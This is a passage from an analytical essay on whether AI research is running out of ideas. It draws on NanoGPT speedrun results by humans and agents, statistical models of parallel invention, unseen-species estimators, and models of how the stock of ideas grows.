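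METR expects costs to rise again over a wider range. The flat stretch also depends on rough estimates of people's time, which leave out, for example, the 500 hours one contestant spent on general thinking and discussion. The contestants said good ideas were becoming scarcer but their tools and intuition were improving. Costs could therefore have stayed flat because better tools made up for having fewer ideas left to find.

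It is also unclear how much we can learn about leading AI systems from a contest with such a small model. A commenter on the forum post *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compares the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*. Many of the tricks may work only at this size, though Muon is a strong counterexample.

### What AI agents have added

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that AI agents struggled to reproduce old NanoGPT records, even with hints about how people had set them. By April 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated none of the four as deep, though they resembled typical human records from the same period. One agent found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

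Tests in 2026 gave very different impressions of how good the agents had become. METR ran six agents on the main contest, with up to $10,000 each for AI use and computing power. The company Recursive entered its own automated system (BestHub, *Recursive AI's First Results*). Prime Intellect ran two tests on a variant of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and lets entrants change little besides the optimizer and its settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported the first in May, and *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported the second, which covered 18 models, in August.

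| Test | Conditions | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May | Agents could read human entries | 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990 |
| BestHub on Recursive, June | Main contest | 77.5 seconds, down from 79.7 |
| METR | Main contest, starting from a March record | Training about 1.5% faster |
| Prime Intellect, August | No internet, starting from a basic version | 2,726 steps, against a human record of 2,600 |

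Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology. In under three days, agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

Some of the disagreement comes from the different starting points. METR's agents had to improve a program that people had already refined 78 times. Prime Intellect's August agents began with a basic version at 3,290 steps, so they could make large gains with methods already in the research literature. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record.

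The two tests also used different models. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best in METR's test, closed only 39% of the gap in Prime Intellect's, so METR's result may already understate what the best agents can do. METR concluded that agents were cheaper than people only for small budgets, up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, and that they had made little difference to the contest so far.

Access to other people's ideas also seems to matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human entries, and 3,234 in August, when it could not. The May agents also ran for longer, and staff stepped in about 100 times, so access to human ideas may not explain the whole difference.

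Agents have been weak at inventing methods in these tests. In one part of the May experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new method either, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was because of the contest or the models. Agents with this weakness would need people to supply most of the new methods, but they could still speed up AI research considerably, since small changes and borrowed ideas produced most of the speedrun's gains.

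## Parallel invention as a sign of maturity

Several AI teams may hit on the same idea at once because few ideas are left or because many more people are looking. Both conditions raise the share of discoveries made more than once, so to use parallel invention as evidence about the S-curve, we also need to know how many people were searching.

### How often people make the same discovery

Sociologists began collecting cases a century ago. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) recounts that Ogburn and Thomas searched from 1420 to 1901 and found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

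The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science contains thousands of cases of parallel discovery, which he called *multiples*. He thought they were the normal pattern. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton saw a single discovery as a multiple that someone had cut short by publishing first. Part of the evidence was scientists' anxiety about priority, since they would have no need to hurry if no one else were close to the same discovery.

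The legal scholar Mark Lemley made an even stronger claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He wrote that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from an accident or a failed experiment. John Howells and Ron Katznelson reviewed the patents and court decisions in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (IPWatchdog, 2011) and concluded that the history did not support Lemley's claim. Lemley rejected the critique in *Lemley Responds* (2011).

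Disputes like this are hard to settle because they require deciding what counts as the same invention. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed a telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray, and that the legal fight lasted until 1879. Their designs count as one invention under the label "the telephone," but they were not identical.

Lists of famous cases also cannot show how common parallel invention is, because nobody compiled the discoveries that happened only once. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects studies that tried to count both:

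| What researchers examined | Share with more than one independent find |
|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Lasting new keywords in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | up to 5.6% |
| US patent applications, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | at most 0.02% |

Clancy infers the survey figure from the 1.2% of scientists who said someone had already beaten them to their current project, assuming that the scientists surveyed were halfway through their projects on average. The keyword figure is probably too high because one author could introduce the same word in two papers.

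These rates are far below Lemley's "almost all", but important discoveries attract more researchers. Proteins that several teams solved independently received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Lemley's claim about major technologies could therefore be roughly right even if most discoveries are made only once.

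Clancy also uses these rates to estimate how likely an idea is to stay undiscovered if its discoverer gives up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of finding it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. At 10% a year, which Clancy considers plausible for important ideas, that chance drops to 12%.

The First World War offers a rough test of whether discoveries are inevitable. It split scientists into two camps, and citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The two camps' paper titles grew less alike each year until the war ended, but if discoveries were inevitable, both camps should have kept working on much the same things.

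### Apples and blindfolds

In lectures published in 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to picking apples. A thousand blindfolded people reach into a tree with a thousand apples, and each grabs one at random. Some apples end up in one hand, some in several, and some stay untouched.

To generalise this, let $n$ searchers each hit on one of $K$ findable ideas at random. The average number of finds per idea is

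$$m = \frac{n}{K}$$

One searcher misses a particular idea with probability $1 - 1/K$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1 - 1/K)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-m}$ when $K$ is large. The chance that exactly $k$ people find the idea follows the *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events:

$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

The chance that at least one person finds the idea is $1 - e^{-m}$, and the chance that exactly one does is $me^{-m}$. Among the ideas that someone has found, the share with more than one finder is therefore

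$$\frac{1 - e^{-m} - me^{-m}}{1 - e^{-m}} = 1 - \frac{m}{e^m - 1}$$

The table shows this *repeat share* for three values of $m$:

| | $m = 0.5$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas nobody finds | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Ideas one person finds | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Ideas several people find | 9% | 26% | 59% |
| Repeat share | 23% | 42% | 69% |

For example, at $m = 0.5$ people find 39% of the ideas, and 9% of all ideas have more than one finder. The repeat share is 9 divided by 39, or 23%. At $m = 2$, it is 59 divided by 86, or 69%.

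Price compared the model's predictions for $m = 1$ with 264 multiples Merton had collected. With a thousand apples, the model predicts 184 pairs, 61 triples and 15 quadruples. Merton's collection had 179, 51 and 17.

### Why crowding and exhaustion look alike

Because $m$ is the number of searchers divided by the number of findable ideas, it doubles if money brings in twice as many researchers. It also doubles if half the ideas run out. The table starts with 100 searchers and 200 ideas, then changes one or both:

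| | Searchers | Findable ideas | $m$ | Repeat share | Different ideas found | Found per 100 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 23% | 79 | 79 |
| Early-stage: ideas grow with searchers | 400 | 800 | 0.5 | 23% | 315 | 79 |
| Funding-driven: more searchers, same ideas | 400 | 200 | 2 | 69% | 173 | 43 |
| Slowing breakthroughs: more searchers, far fewer ideas | 400 | 50 | 8 | 99.7% | 50 | 12.5 |
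| Same searchers, fewer ideas | 100 | 50 | 2 | 69% | 43 | 43 |

The repeat share is 69% both when the number of searchers quadruples and when three quarters of the ideas disappear, so it can't distinguish a boom from a decline on its own. Discoveries more than double in the first case and fall by almost half in the second.

In this model, the number of discoveries per searcher depends only on $m$, so a rising share of repeats always means each searcher finds less. That would count against the early-stage reading. We would have to compare the growth of $m$ with the growth in the number of searchers to choose between the other two readings. If both quadruple, the stock of ideas has not changed, and research is just more crowded. If $m$ grows much faster than the number of searchers, ideas are running out.

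AI research has been growing so fast that crowding alone could greatly raise the repeat share. According to Tadepalli, staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. If $m$ started at 0.5 and the stock of ideas stayed the same, that growth would raise the repeat share from 23% to 48% after one year and 83% after two.

We rarely know how many people were working on a problem. Merton pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. AI companies don't publish lists of their abandoned projects either.

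### Searchers without blindfolds

In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Simonton summarises several tests of the Poisson model. In a 1978 test, the model predicted almost all the variation in how many people made each discovery, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A 1979 study of 579 multiples found the most support for chance, ahead of the idea that the spirit of the age makes discoveries inevitable. Simonton's fits also imply that more than a third of possible discoveries have no discoverer.

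The main criticism is that discoveries are not independent. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued that news of a discovery spreads and makes a second one less likely. They preferred a *contagious* Poisson model, in which one discovery changes the chance of the next. Simonton replied in 1986 that the effect was small in three data sets and went the other way, with one discovery slightly raising the chance of another.

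Merton's numbers show the same slight departure from chance. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to pairs is $m/3$, and that of quadruples to triples is $m/4$. Merton's 179 pairs and 51 triples imply that $m$ is 0.85, but the triples and 17 quadruples imply 1.33. Merton also counted 17 discoveries with five or more finders, while Price's version predicts about four. Some ideas probably attracted more searchers than others, though historians may also have been more likely to record discoveries with many claimants.

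Even a perfect fit would not show how discovery works. In another 1986 paper, Simonton simulated discovery in six ways, adding complications such as ideas running out, news of other people's successes and failures, and differences in difficulty. All six simulations produced the same distribution of repeat discoveries but left different numbers of ideas undiscovered. That distribution alone therefore cannot show whether a field is running out of ideas, and it is unreliable for estimating how many remain.

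The blindfold is the least realistic part of Price's picture, because researchers can see which ideas look promising. Suppose 500 searchers each pick one of 1,000 ideas. If they pick at random, about 23% of the ideas found will be found more than once. Now suppose half the searchers pursue the 50 most obvious ideas and the rest search the remaining 950 at random. Of the obvious ideas that are found, 97% are found more than once, compared with 13% of the others. A historian who studied the famous discoveries would conclude that the field was exhausted, although 73% of its ideas were still undiscovered. A recent breakthrough can create the same pattern, so parallel invention can be a sign of a young field, as Ayres suggested.

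The speed at which news travels matters too. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), an essay about mathematicians who independently proved the same theorem, models each proof as an arrival in a Poisson process. It assumes that researchers work in isolation, which was more realistic before email and across the Cold War divide. If researchers stop looking when they hear that someone has succeeded, a second find has to happen before the news reaches them. Let $r$ be the rate at which the remaining searchers would find the idea and $w$ the delay before they hear. The chance of a second find is then

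$$1 - e^{-rw}$$

If other teams would independently find an idea about once a year on average, the chance that one of them repeats the discovery before it is published is 63% with a one-year publication delay, but only 8% with a one-month delay. AI researchers often post papers online as soon as they finish them, so there may be few repeats even when many teams are working on the same idea.

### How researchers detect parallel inventions

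Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, wanted to use it to find research that scientists had unknowingly repeated. He recalls in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* (2004) that Merton's discussion of multiples in a 1961 article supported this interest.

Clancy describes Michaël Bikard's modern version of the idea. When scientists credit two teams with the same discovery, they tend to cite both papers inside the same brackets. Bikard's program looks for pairs of papers that scientists often cite this way. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers had similar text and dates, and journals had often printed them back to back.

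This method is good at finding examples, but it can't give a reliable rate of parallel invention. Each paper in a pair needs at least five citations, and the program needs the full text of at least three later papers that cite both. Clancy could not work out how many of PubMed's 29.3 million papers met these conditions. In AI, the program would miss any method that a company never published. It might also produce false pairs, because AI authors often cite several loosely related papers in one set of brackets.

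Patent disputes are another source of data. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office had to investigate competing claims. Protein research has the best records. Scientists submit each protein structure to a shared database before publication, and the database usually keeps it confidential, so researchers can later see which teams had finished the same work without knowing about each other.

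Most fields have no such record, and many second discoveries go unreported. Someone who learns that another team has already published may drop the project or turn it into a different paper. Simonton concluded that lists of multiples may greatly undercount them, especially those with only two or three discoverers.

Fast publication also prevents some repeats. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. When it began publishing them after 18 months, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%.

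In AI, two teams may also take the same next step a month after reading the same preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Even if neither copied the other, their discoveries are not independent in the way the Poisson model requires, because both started from the same paper. Researchers moving between companies cause a similar problem. If a company announces a method soon after hiring someone from a competitor, outsiders can't tell whether the company invented it or the new employee brought the idea.

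Secrecy makes parallel invention more common but harder to count. When companies hide their methods, competitors have to rediscover them, and outsiders never hear about most of those rediscoveries.

### Parallel invention in AI

The best-known case is backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each adjustable number in a neural network contributed to an error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying algorithm in a 1970 thesis in Helsinki, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described a version in a 1974 thesis at Harvard. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published one in 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous.

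People kept reinventing backpropagation because they worked in different disciplines and hadn't heard of the earlier versions. Few people worked on neural networks for much of that period, so crowding is an unlikely explanation. The field wasn't running out of ideas either, since most of modern AI came later.

The variational autoencoder fits Price's picture more closely. It learns to compress data into a short list of numbers and to generate new examples from such lists. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted theirs on 16 January 2014. Both papers used the same trick to let backpropagation work through a random step. A paper like this usually takes months, so the DeepMind team had probably done most of its work before the other paper appeared.

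That trick did not work for choices between separate options, such as which word to use, and extending it was an obvious next step. Two teams posted nearly identical solutions, the Concrete distribution and Gumbel-Softmax, on 2 and 3 November 2016. A major conference had a deadline that week, which partly explains the close dates. Both teams also included researchers from Google or its sister company DeepMind. Still, the Gumbel-Softmax paper describes the other team's discovery as independent.

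On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies released reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. The companies' reports described similar training methods. Both used reinforcement learning, mostly by checking final answers. Neither searched through a tree of possible next steps or graded each step of the reasoning, two more complicated techniques that many researchers had expected to need.

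DeepSeek and Moonshot may well have worked out these simplifications separately, but neither discovered reasoning models independently of OpenAI. When OpenAI released o1-preview four months earlier, it said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that more of this training improved performance. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. Their quick success fits a new area with obvious next steps at least as well as it fits a field running out of ideas.

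A dispute from 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish independence. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Even if OpenAI is right, its researchers could have learned where to search just by hearing that the method looked promising.

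As AI does more of the research, it will become even harder to judge whether inventions are independent. Two companies that ask the same model for ideas may get the same answer, even if their staff never communicate. The share of inventions that are repeats could then rise without any change in the number of companies or the stock of ideas.

None of the studies Clancy collects gives a separate rate for AI. A handful of well-known cases are not enough to estimate that rate, because people remember the cases involving important ideas, and parallel invention is most common for those.

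AI agents could let researchers count parallel inventions on a small scale. In Prime Intellect's August 2026 test on the NanoGPT problem, 153 runs started from the same program without internet access. Researchers could count how many runs found each improvement. They would know the total number of runs, including those that failed, and no run could have copied another's success. Runs of the same model would share its tendencies, so the fairest comparison would be between different models.

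## Estimating how many ideas are left

When researchers keep finding the same ideas, they have probably found most of those within reach. Ecologists use similar repeats to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. There seems to be no such estimate for AI research, and one would be hard to trust. Models of invention also differ in whether they treat the *idea space*, the set of useful ideas that people could find, as fixed or as growing with each discovery.

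### Counting species nobody has seen

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes this from the question of how many species exist in total. For AI, Corbet's question is how many discoveries to expect in the next few years, while the second is closer to asking where the S-curve's ceiling is.

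Both estimates start from how many species the collector caught once, how many twice, and so on. Catching many species only once suggests that many more remain uncaught, whereas few are missing if nearly every species has turned up several times.

The usual estimate of the total comes from the statistician Anne Chao. It is easiest to see with the Poisson model of discovery, in which each idea has $m$ finders on average. Let $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the numbers of ideas with no finder, one finder and two finders. In that model $f_1 = m f_0$ and $f_2 = \tfrac{m}{2} f_1$, so $m = 2f_2/f_1$ and

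$$f_0 = \frac{f_1}{m} = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose a field has found 100 ideas, 80 of them once and 15 twice. The formula gives $80^2/30$, or about 213 ideas still unseen. If 40 had been found once and 40 twice, the estimate would be 20.

The Good–Toulmin estimator answers Corbet's question. If researchers double their total search effort, it predicts that they will find $f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \dots$ new ideas.

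| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas found once, twice, three times, four times | 80, 15, 5, 0 | 40, 40, 15, 5 |
| Ideas still unseen (Chao) | at least 213 | at least 20 |
| New ideas from as much searching again (Good–Toulmin) | 70 | 10 |

The Good–Toulmin estimator can forecast new discoveries only a short way ahead. Eriksson explains that it becomes unusable once the new search is much larger than the old one, and that very long forecasts need an extra assumption about how rare the remaining species are. If AI research effort triples every year, cumulative effort doubles in less than eight months, so even a perfect record of past discoveries would support a forecast of less than a year.

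### How AI research breaks the assumptions

Chao's formula estimates the minimum number of unseen ideas. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, the estimate is unbiased only if species seen once or never are about equally easy to detect. AI ideas differ greatly in difficulty. If 100 easy ideas had an average of two finders each, and 900 hard ones had an average of 0.05, the formula would estimate about 87 unseen ideas when the true number was about 870. Major new methods are presumably among the hard ideas, so a low estimate would be weak evidence that few of them are left.

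Researchers also influence each other, which can raise or lower the estimate. If 15 of the one-off ideas in Field A were copied and someone mistook the copies for independent finds, the estimate would fall from 213 to 70. If half of the second finders in Field B had heard about the first find and stopped working on the idea, there would be 60 ideas found once and 20 found twice, and the estimate would rise from 20 to 90.

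If 2–3% of discoveries have a second independent finder, a rate Clancy considers plausible, the formula implies 16 to 24 undiscovered ideas for every one found. That ratio would suggest a young field, but the rate comes from other sciences, and abandoned projects lower it, which raises the estimate of ideas left.

The method also assumes that the stock of ideas stays the same during the count, but in AI, discoveries add to it. For example, researchers could improve the transformer's attention mechanism only after attention had been invented.

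Finally, as with parallel inventions, someone has to decide what counts as one idea, and the estimate depends on that choice. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao's formula to music, calls the choice of what to treat as a "species" a crucial step. In AI research, two ways of scoring a model's answers during reinforcement learning could be one idea or two.

### Estimates for product ideas and AI-written ideas

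The effect of that choice is visible in Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, who estimated the number of possible ideas for new products and businesses. Their students proposed 1,368 ideas in five areas, and other students judged which were essentially identical. With $T$ equally likely ideas in total, $N$ proposals should contain

$$u = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

different ones. In the narrowest area, classroom technology, 311 proposals contained 271 different ideas, which implies a total of 1,103. In the broadest, web products, the estimate was 2,735, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,493 to 4,762.

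In those figures, two ideas count as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both said so. A modest change in the threshold, to 50%, leaves only 216 different ideas among the classroom proposals. The same formula then gives a total of about 400, almost two thirds lower than the earlier estimate.

Kornish and Ulrich also dropped the assumption that all ideas are equally likely, which raised their estimates by only 4–10%. But they took the likelihoods from ideas that students had proposed, so the test could not detect a large group of ideas that almost nobody would think of. Their estimates also apply only to people similar to those students. As they point out, schoolchildren asked to invent surgical instruments would produce a different set of ideas from surgeons.

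The same is true of language models. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) used this method to estimate how many different product ideas GPT-4 could generate. The estimate was about 3,700 with a basic prompt and 4,700 when the prompt asked the model to work in several steps. The number of possible products was the same in both cases, so the method was measuring how many ideas GPT-4 could produce with a given prompt.

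*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) contains the closest thing to an application of this method to AI research. A language model produced 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, and only 200 per topic were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. The Kornish and Ulrich formula would put the total at 200, which means the system had no new ideas left to produce. It doesn't mean that each topic had only 200 ideas left.

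Later work points to a gap between the ideas models propose and the ideas people propose. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how far each of 200 human product ideas was from the most similar AI idea. When the pool of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell by 12%, but the distance for the human idea that was hardest to match fell by only 7%. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the background literature that 11,683 research papers had drawn on. The models' ideas differed in kind from the humans', especially in the reasons for pursuing them. If companies leave more of the search for ideas to models, they could get many repeats and miss many ideas that people would have found.

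### Fixed stocks and growing ones

In a fixed idea space, discoveries must eventually dry up. If effort grows exponentially, the total number of discoveries follows an S-curve over time.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed instead that each new thing brings further things within reach. He called everything one step away from what already exists the *adjacent possible*. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models this with an urn of coloured balls. At each step, someone draws a ball and puts it back with $\rho$ extra copies, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add $\nu + 1$ balls in colours new to the urn.

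The number of different colours drawn, $D$, then depends on the number of draws, $N$:

$$D \sim N^{\nu/\rho} \ \text{ if } \nu < \rho, \qquad D \sim N \ \text{ if } \nu > \rho$$

If $\nu$ is half of $\rho$, 100 times as many draws produce 10 times as many novelties, so new colours keep getting rarer but never run out. If $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, new colours arrive at a steady rate. Tria and colleagues found the slowing pattern in Wikipedia edits, the words of texts, online tags and people's music listening. Their data did not cover research, where a new idea also has to work.

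Early counts can't always show whether the stock of ideas is fixed or growing. Eriksson describes an estimator for cases where rare species follow a power law. The number of species found then grows as effort to the power of $f_1/S$, where $S$ is the number found so far. In Field A that power is 0.8, so a tenfold increase in total effort would raise the count from 100 ideas to 631, and further effort would keep raising it without limit. The same 100 finds could also have come from a fixed stock of several hundred ideas.

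Economists have reached similar conclusions from the fact that most new ideas combine old ones. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared combining ideas to crossing old plant varieties to breed new ones. He argued that the number of combinations grows so fast that the ultimate limit on growth is how many potential ideas people can process into usable form.

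But most combinations are useless. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, quotes the economist George Akerlof, who responded to such calculations by asking whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones therefore treats the quality of each combination as a random draw and tracks the best one found so far.

After $K$ draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about $1/K$ for any distribution, but the size of the improvement depends on the distribution's tail. The economist Samuel Kortum had assumed a Pareto distribution, whose fat tail contains some extremely good ideas. Each record then beats the last by a similar percentage on average, so an exponentially growing number of draws gives exponential progress. With a thin tail, such as that of an exponential distribution, each record adds a similar amount rather than a similar percentage. The best result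 then grows with the logarithm of $K$, so doubling it requires squaring the number of draws, for example from a thousand to a million.

Jones shows that combinations can supply that many draws. People can make $2^N$ recipes from $N$ ingredients, so doubling the ingredients from 10 to 20 raises the number of recipes from 1,024 to over a million. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially and researchers assess every recipe, even a thin tail gives exponential progress.

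| Model | Path if research effort grows exponentially |
|---|---|
| Fixed stock, random search | Discoveries grow exponentially, then level off |
| Urn, $\nu < \rho$ | Discoveries grow exponentially, but more slowly than effort |
| Urn, $\nu > \rho$ | Discoveries grow as fast as effort |
| Weitzman | Growth depends on the capacity to process ideas |
| Kortum, fat tail | Best result grows exponentially |
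| Thin tail, tests grow exponentially | Best result grows by a constant amount |
| Jones, thin tail, ingredients grow exponentially | Best result grows exponentially |

Jones prefers the combination model to Kortum's because it predicts a rising flow of valuable new ideas, while Kortum's predicts a constant one. The numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased, which is reasonable evidence for a rising flow, although incentives to publish and patent have changed too.

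It is less clear that the model fits AI research, because someone has to test the recipes. For performance to keep doubling at a steady rate, the number of tests would have to be squared with each doubling. Computing power for experiments has grown only exponentially, which is far too slow. Exponential progress in AI would then require either a fat tail or a way to dismiss most combinations without trying them. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay by Cunningham (2025), argues that researchers can dismiss combinations this way only if past results help to predict untested ones. If each result is independent of the rest, intelligence doesn't help and progress depends on how much one can test.

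In all the models where the stock of ideas grows, finding ideas still takes research effort. In Kortum's and Jones's models, exponential progress continues only while that effort grows. Funding could therefore be driving AI's acceleration even if the supply of ideas is endless.

### Fruit at different heights

These models treat all searchers alike, but AI agents and people may be able to reach different ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a tree on which humans can reach every apple and agents only the share $\lambda$ nearest the ground. The share of apples left on the tree is

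$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1 - \lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds apples per unit of spending. Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as cheaply as humans, with $r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$:

| Total spending | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples left, humans only | 82% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
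| Apples left, agents only | 57% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Apples left, agents first, then humans | 57% | 42% | 25% | 9% |

Agents start much faster than humans but stall after clearing the lower half of the apples, and humans overtake them at about 7 units of spending. The cheapest plan is to spend the first 2.2 units on agents and the rest on people. Each unit of human effort then removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without agents. Each new generation of agents therefore gives a one-time jump in progress, while the standard models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration.

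An agent's work also doesn't accumulate the way a person's does. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the progress, because the first run already achieves most of what the agent can. Cunningham and Shetty put that limit in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so the figure is very rough.

In one of their examples, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking. Agents have since become able to do much more in at least one field, mathematics, as the AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 showed.

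In an extended version, agents use the apples to grow taller. Progress without humans then sustains itself only if enough apples are just above the agents' current reach. Each doubling of the time horizon has to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. The total number of ideas left matters less than how many are slightly too hard for today's models. Estimates of returns to research can miss this, because they describe the state of a field with a single number and give shallow and deep improvements the same weight.

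The model has a fixed tree and leaves out the cost of experiments. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in reality human discoveries create new openings for agents. The transformer, for instance, made many small improvements possible. With these new openings, agents would stall less often than the model predicts, and the jumps could merge into a smooth trend.

### The human brain as a yardstick

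Another approach is to estimate how much better AI could get, rather than count the ideas left. The human brain shows that learning is possible with far less data and energy than AI now uses. By age 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

The energy gap is smaller than the data gap. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Llama's training took about 31 million chip-hours at up to 700 watts per chip, or some 22 gigawatt-hours, about 6,000 times as much. If efficiency tripled every year, closing the energy gap would take eight years and closing the data gap would take more than ten.

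There are serious objections to these comparisons. Children also learn from what they see, and the optic nerves carry very roughly two megabytes a second. That adds up to more than 100 terabytes by the age of four, compared with about 60 terabytes of text for Llama, so the data gap disappears if visual data is counted. Evolution also shaped the brain before birth, and nobody knows how much training that replaces. Llama can reproduce far more facts than any person, so the two are not learning the same thing. The energy gap depends on chips as well as methods, so AI researchers could not close all of it with better ideas.

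The brain isn't an upper limit either, since there is no reason to think evolution found the best possible way to learn. It is stronger evidence that large improvements are physically possible than that researchers are close to finding them.

### The narrowing of AI research

The number of ideas left also depends on how much of the idea space researchers have explored. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* discusses an analysis by Klinger and colleagues of about 100,000 AI papers up to 2020. The range of topics grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to shrink from the mid-2010s, though the number of papers was rising fast. Research concentrated on a few topics related to deep learning. Companies studied a narrower range than universities, even after adjusting for how much they published, and elite universities such as MIT and Stanford resembled companies.

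The OECD essay gives two economic reasons for this. Popular methods attract tools, data and trained people, which makes them even more attractive. Deep learning, for example, benefited from graphics chips that companies developed for video games. Individual teams also gain more from a quick improvement to the leading method than from a slow attempt to build a rival, even if the field would benefit from having one.

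If most teams work in one area, a species-style estimate would cover only that area and could make AI research look exhausted before it is. Researchers might also combine ideas in unusual ways less often. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, an older technique.

But the essay acknowledges that concentrating on fewer areas might simply save researchers from dead ends. It also acknowledges that its analysis covers only published work and cannot show that companies caused the change. The essay predates the language-model boom, but Brand's finding that AI abstracts kept growing more alike until 2025 suggests that the narrowing continued. This too might reflect researchers avoiding dead ends.

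### Leaps and small steps

Unexplored areas matter most if researchers cannot reach the next major approach by improving the current one. Some forecasters think they can't, arguing that nobody invented the aeroplane by refining carriages or the nuclear bomb by refining TNT. A successor to today's language models might come from an unfashionable line of research.

Others reply that leaps usually turn out to be a series of smaller steps. The transformer built on attention and residual connections, which researchers already had, even though it looks like a sudden break from earlier networks. Small improvements can also add up to a large one, as in the NanoGPT speedrun.

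The two sides are partly talking about different things. A new design can come from a separate line of research without causing a jump in performance. The first cars did not descend from horses, but they were only slightly better as transport. New approaches often start worse than the old ones, and people switch when the new one becomes better. Test scores could therefore stay on a smooth trend even if the method changed completely.

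The transformer's history is weaker evidence than it seems that breakthroughs come from small steps. The earlier work behind it is easy to identify now that we know which line of research succeeded, but in 2014 attention was one promising idea among many. Researchers who only made small improvements to the LSTM might never have arrived at the transformer.

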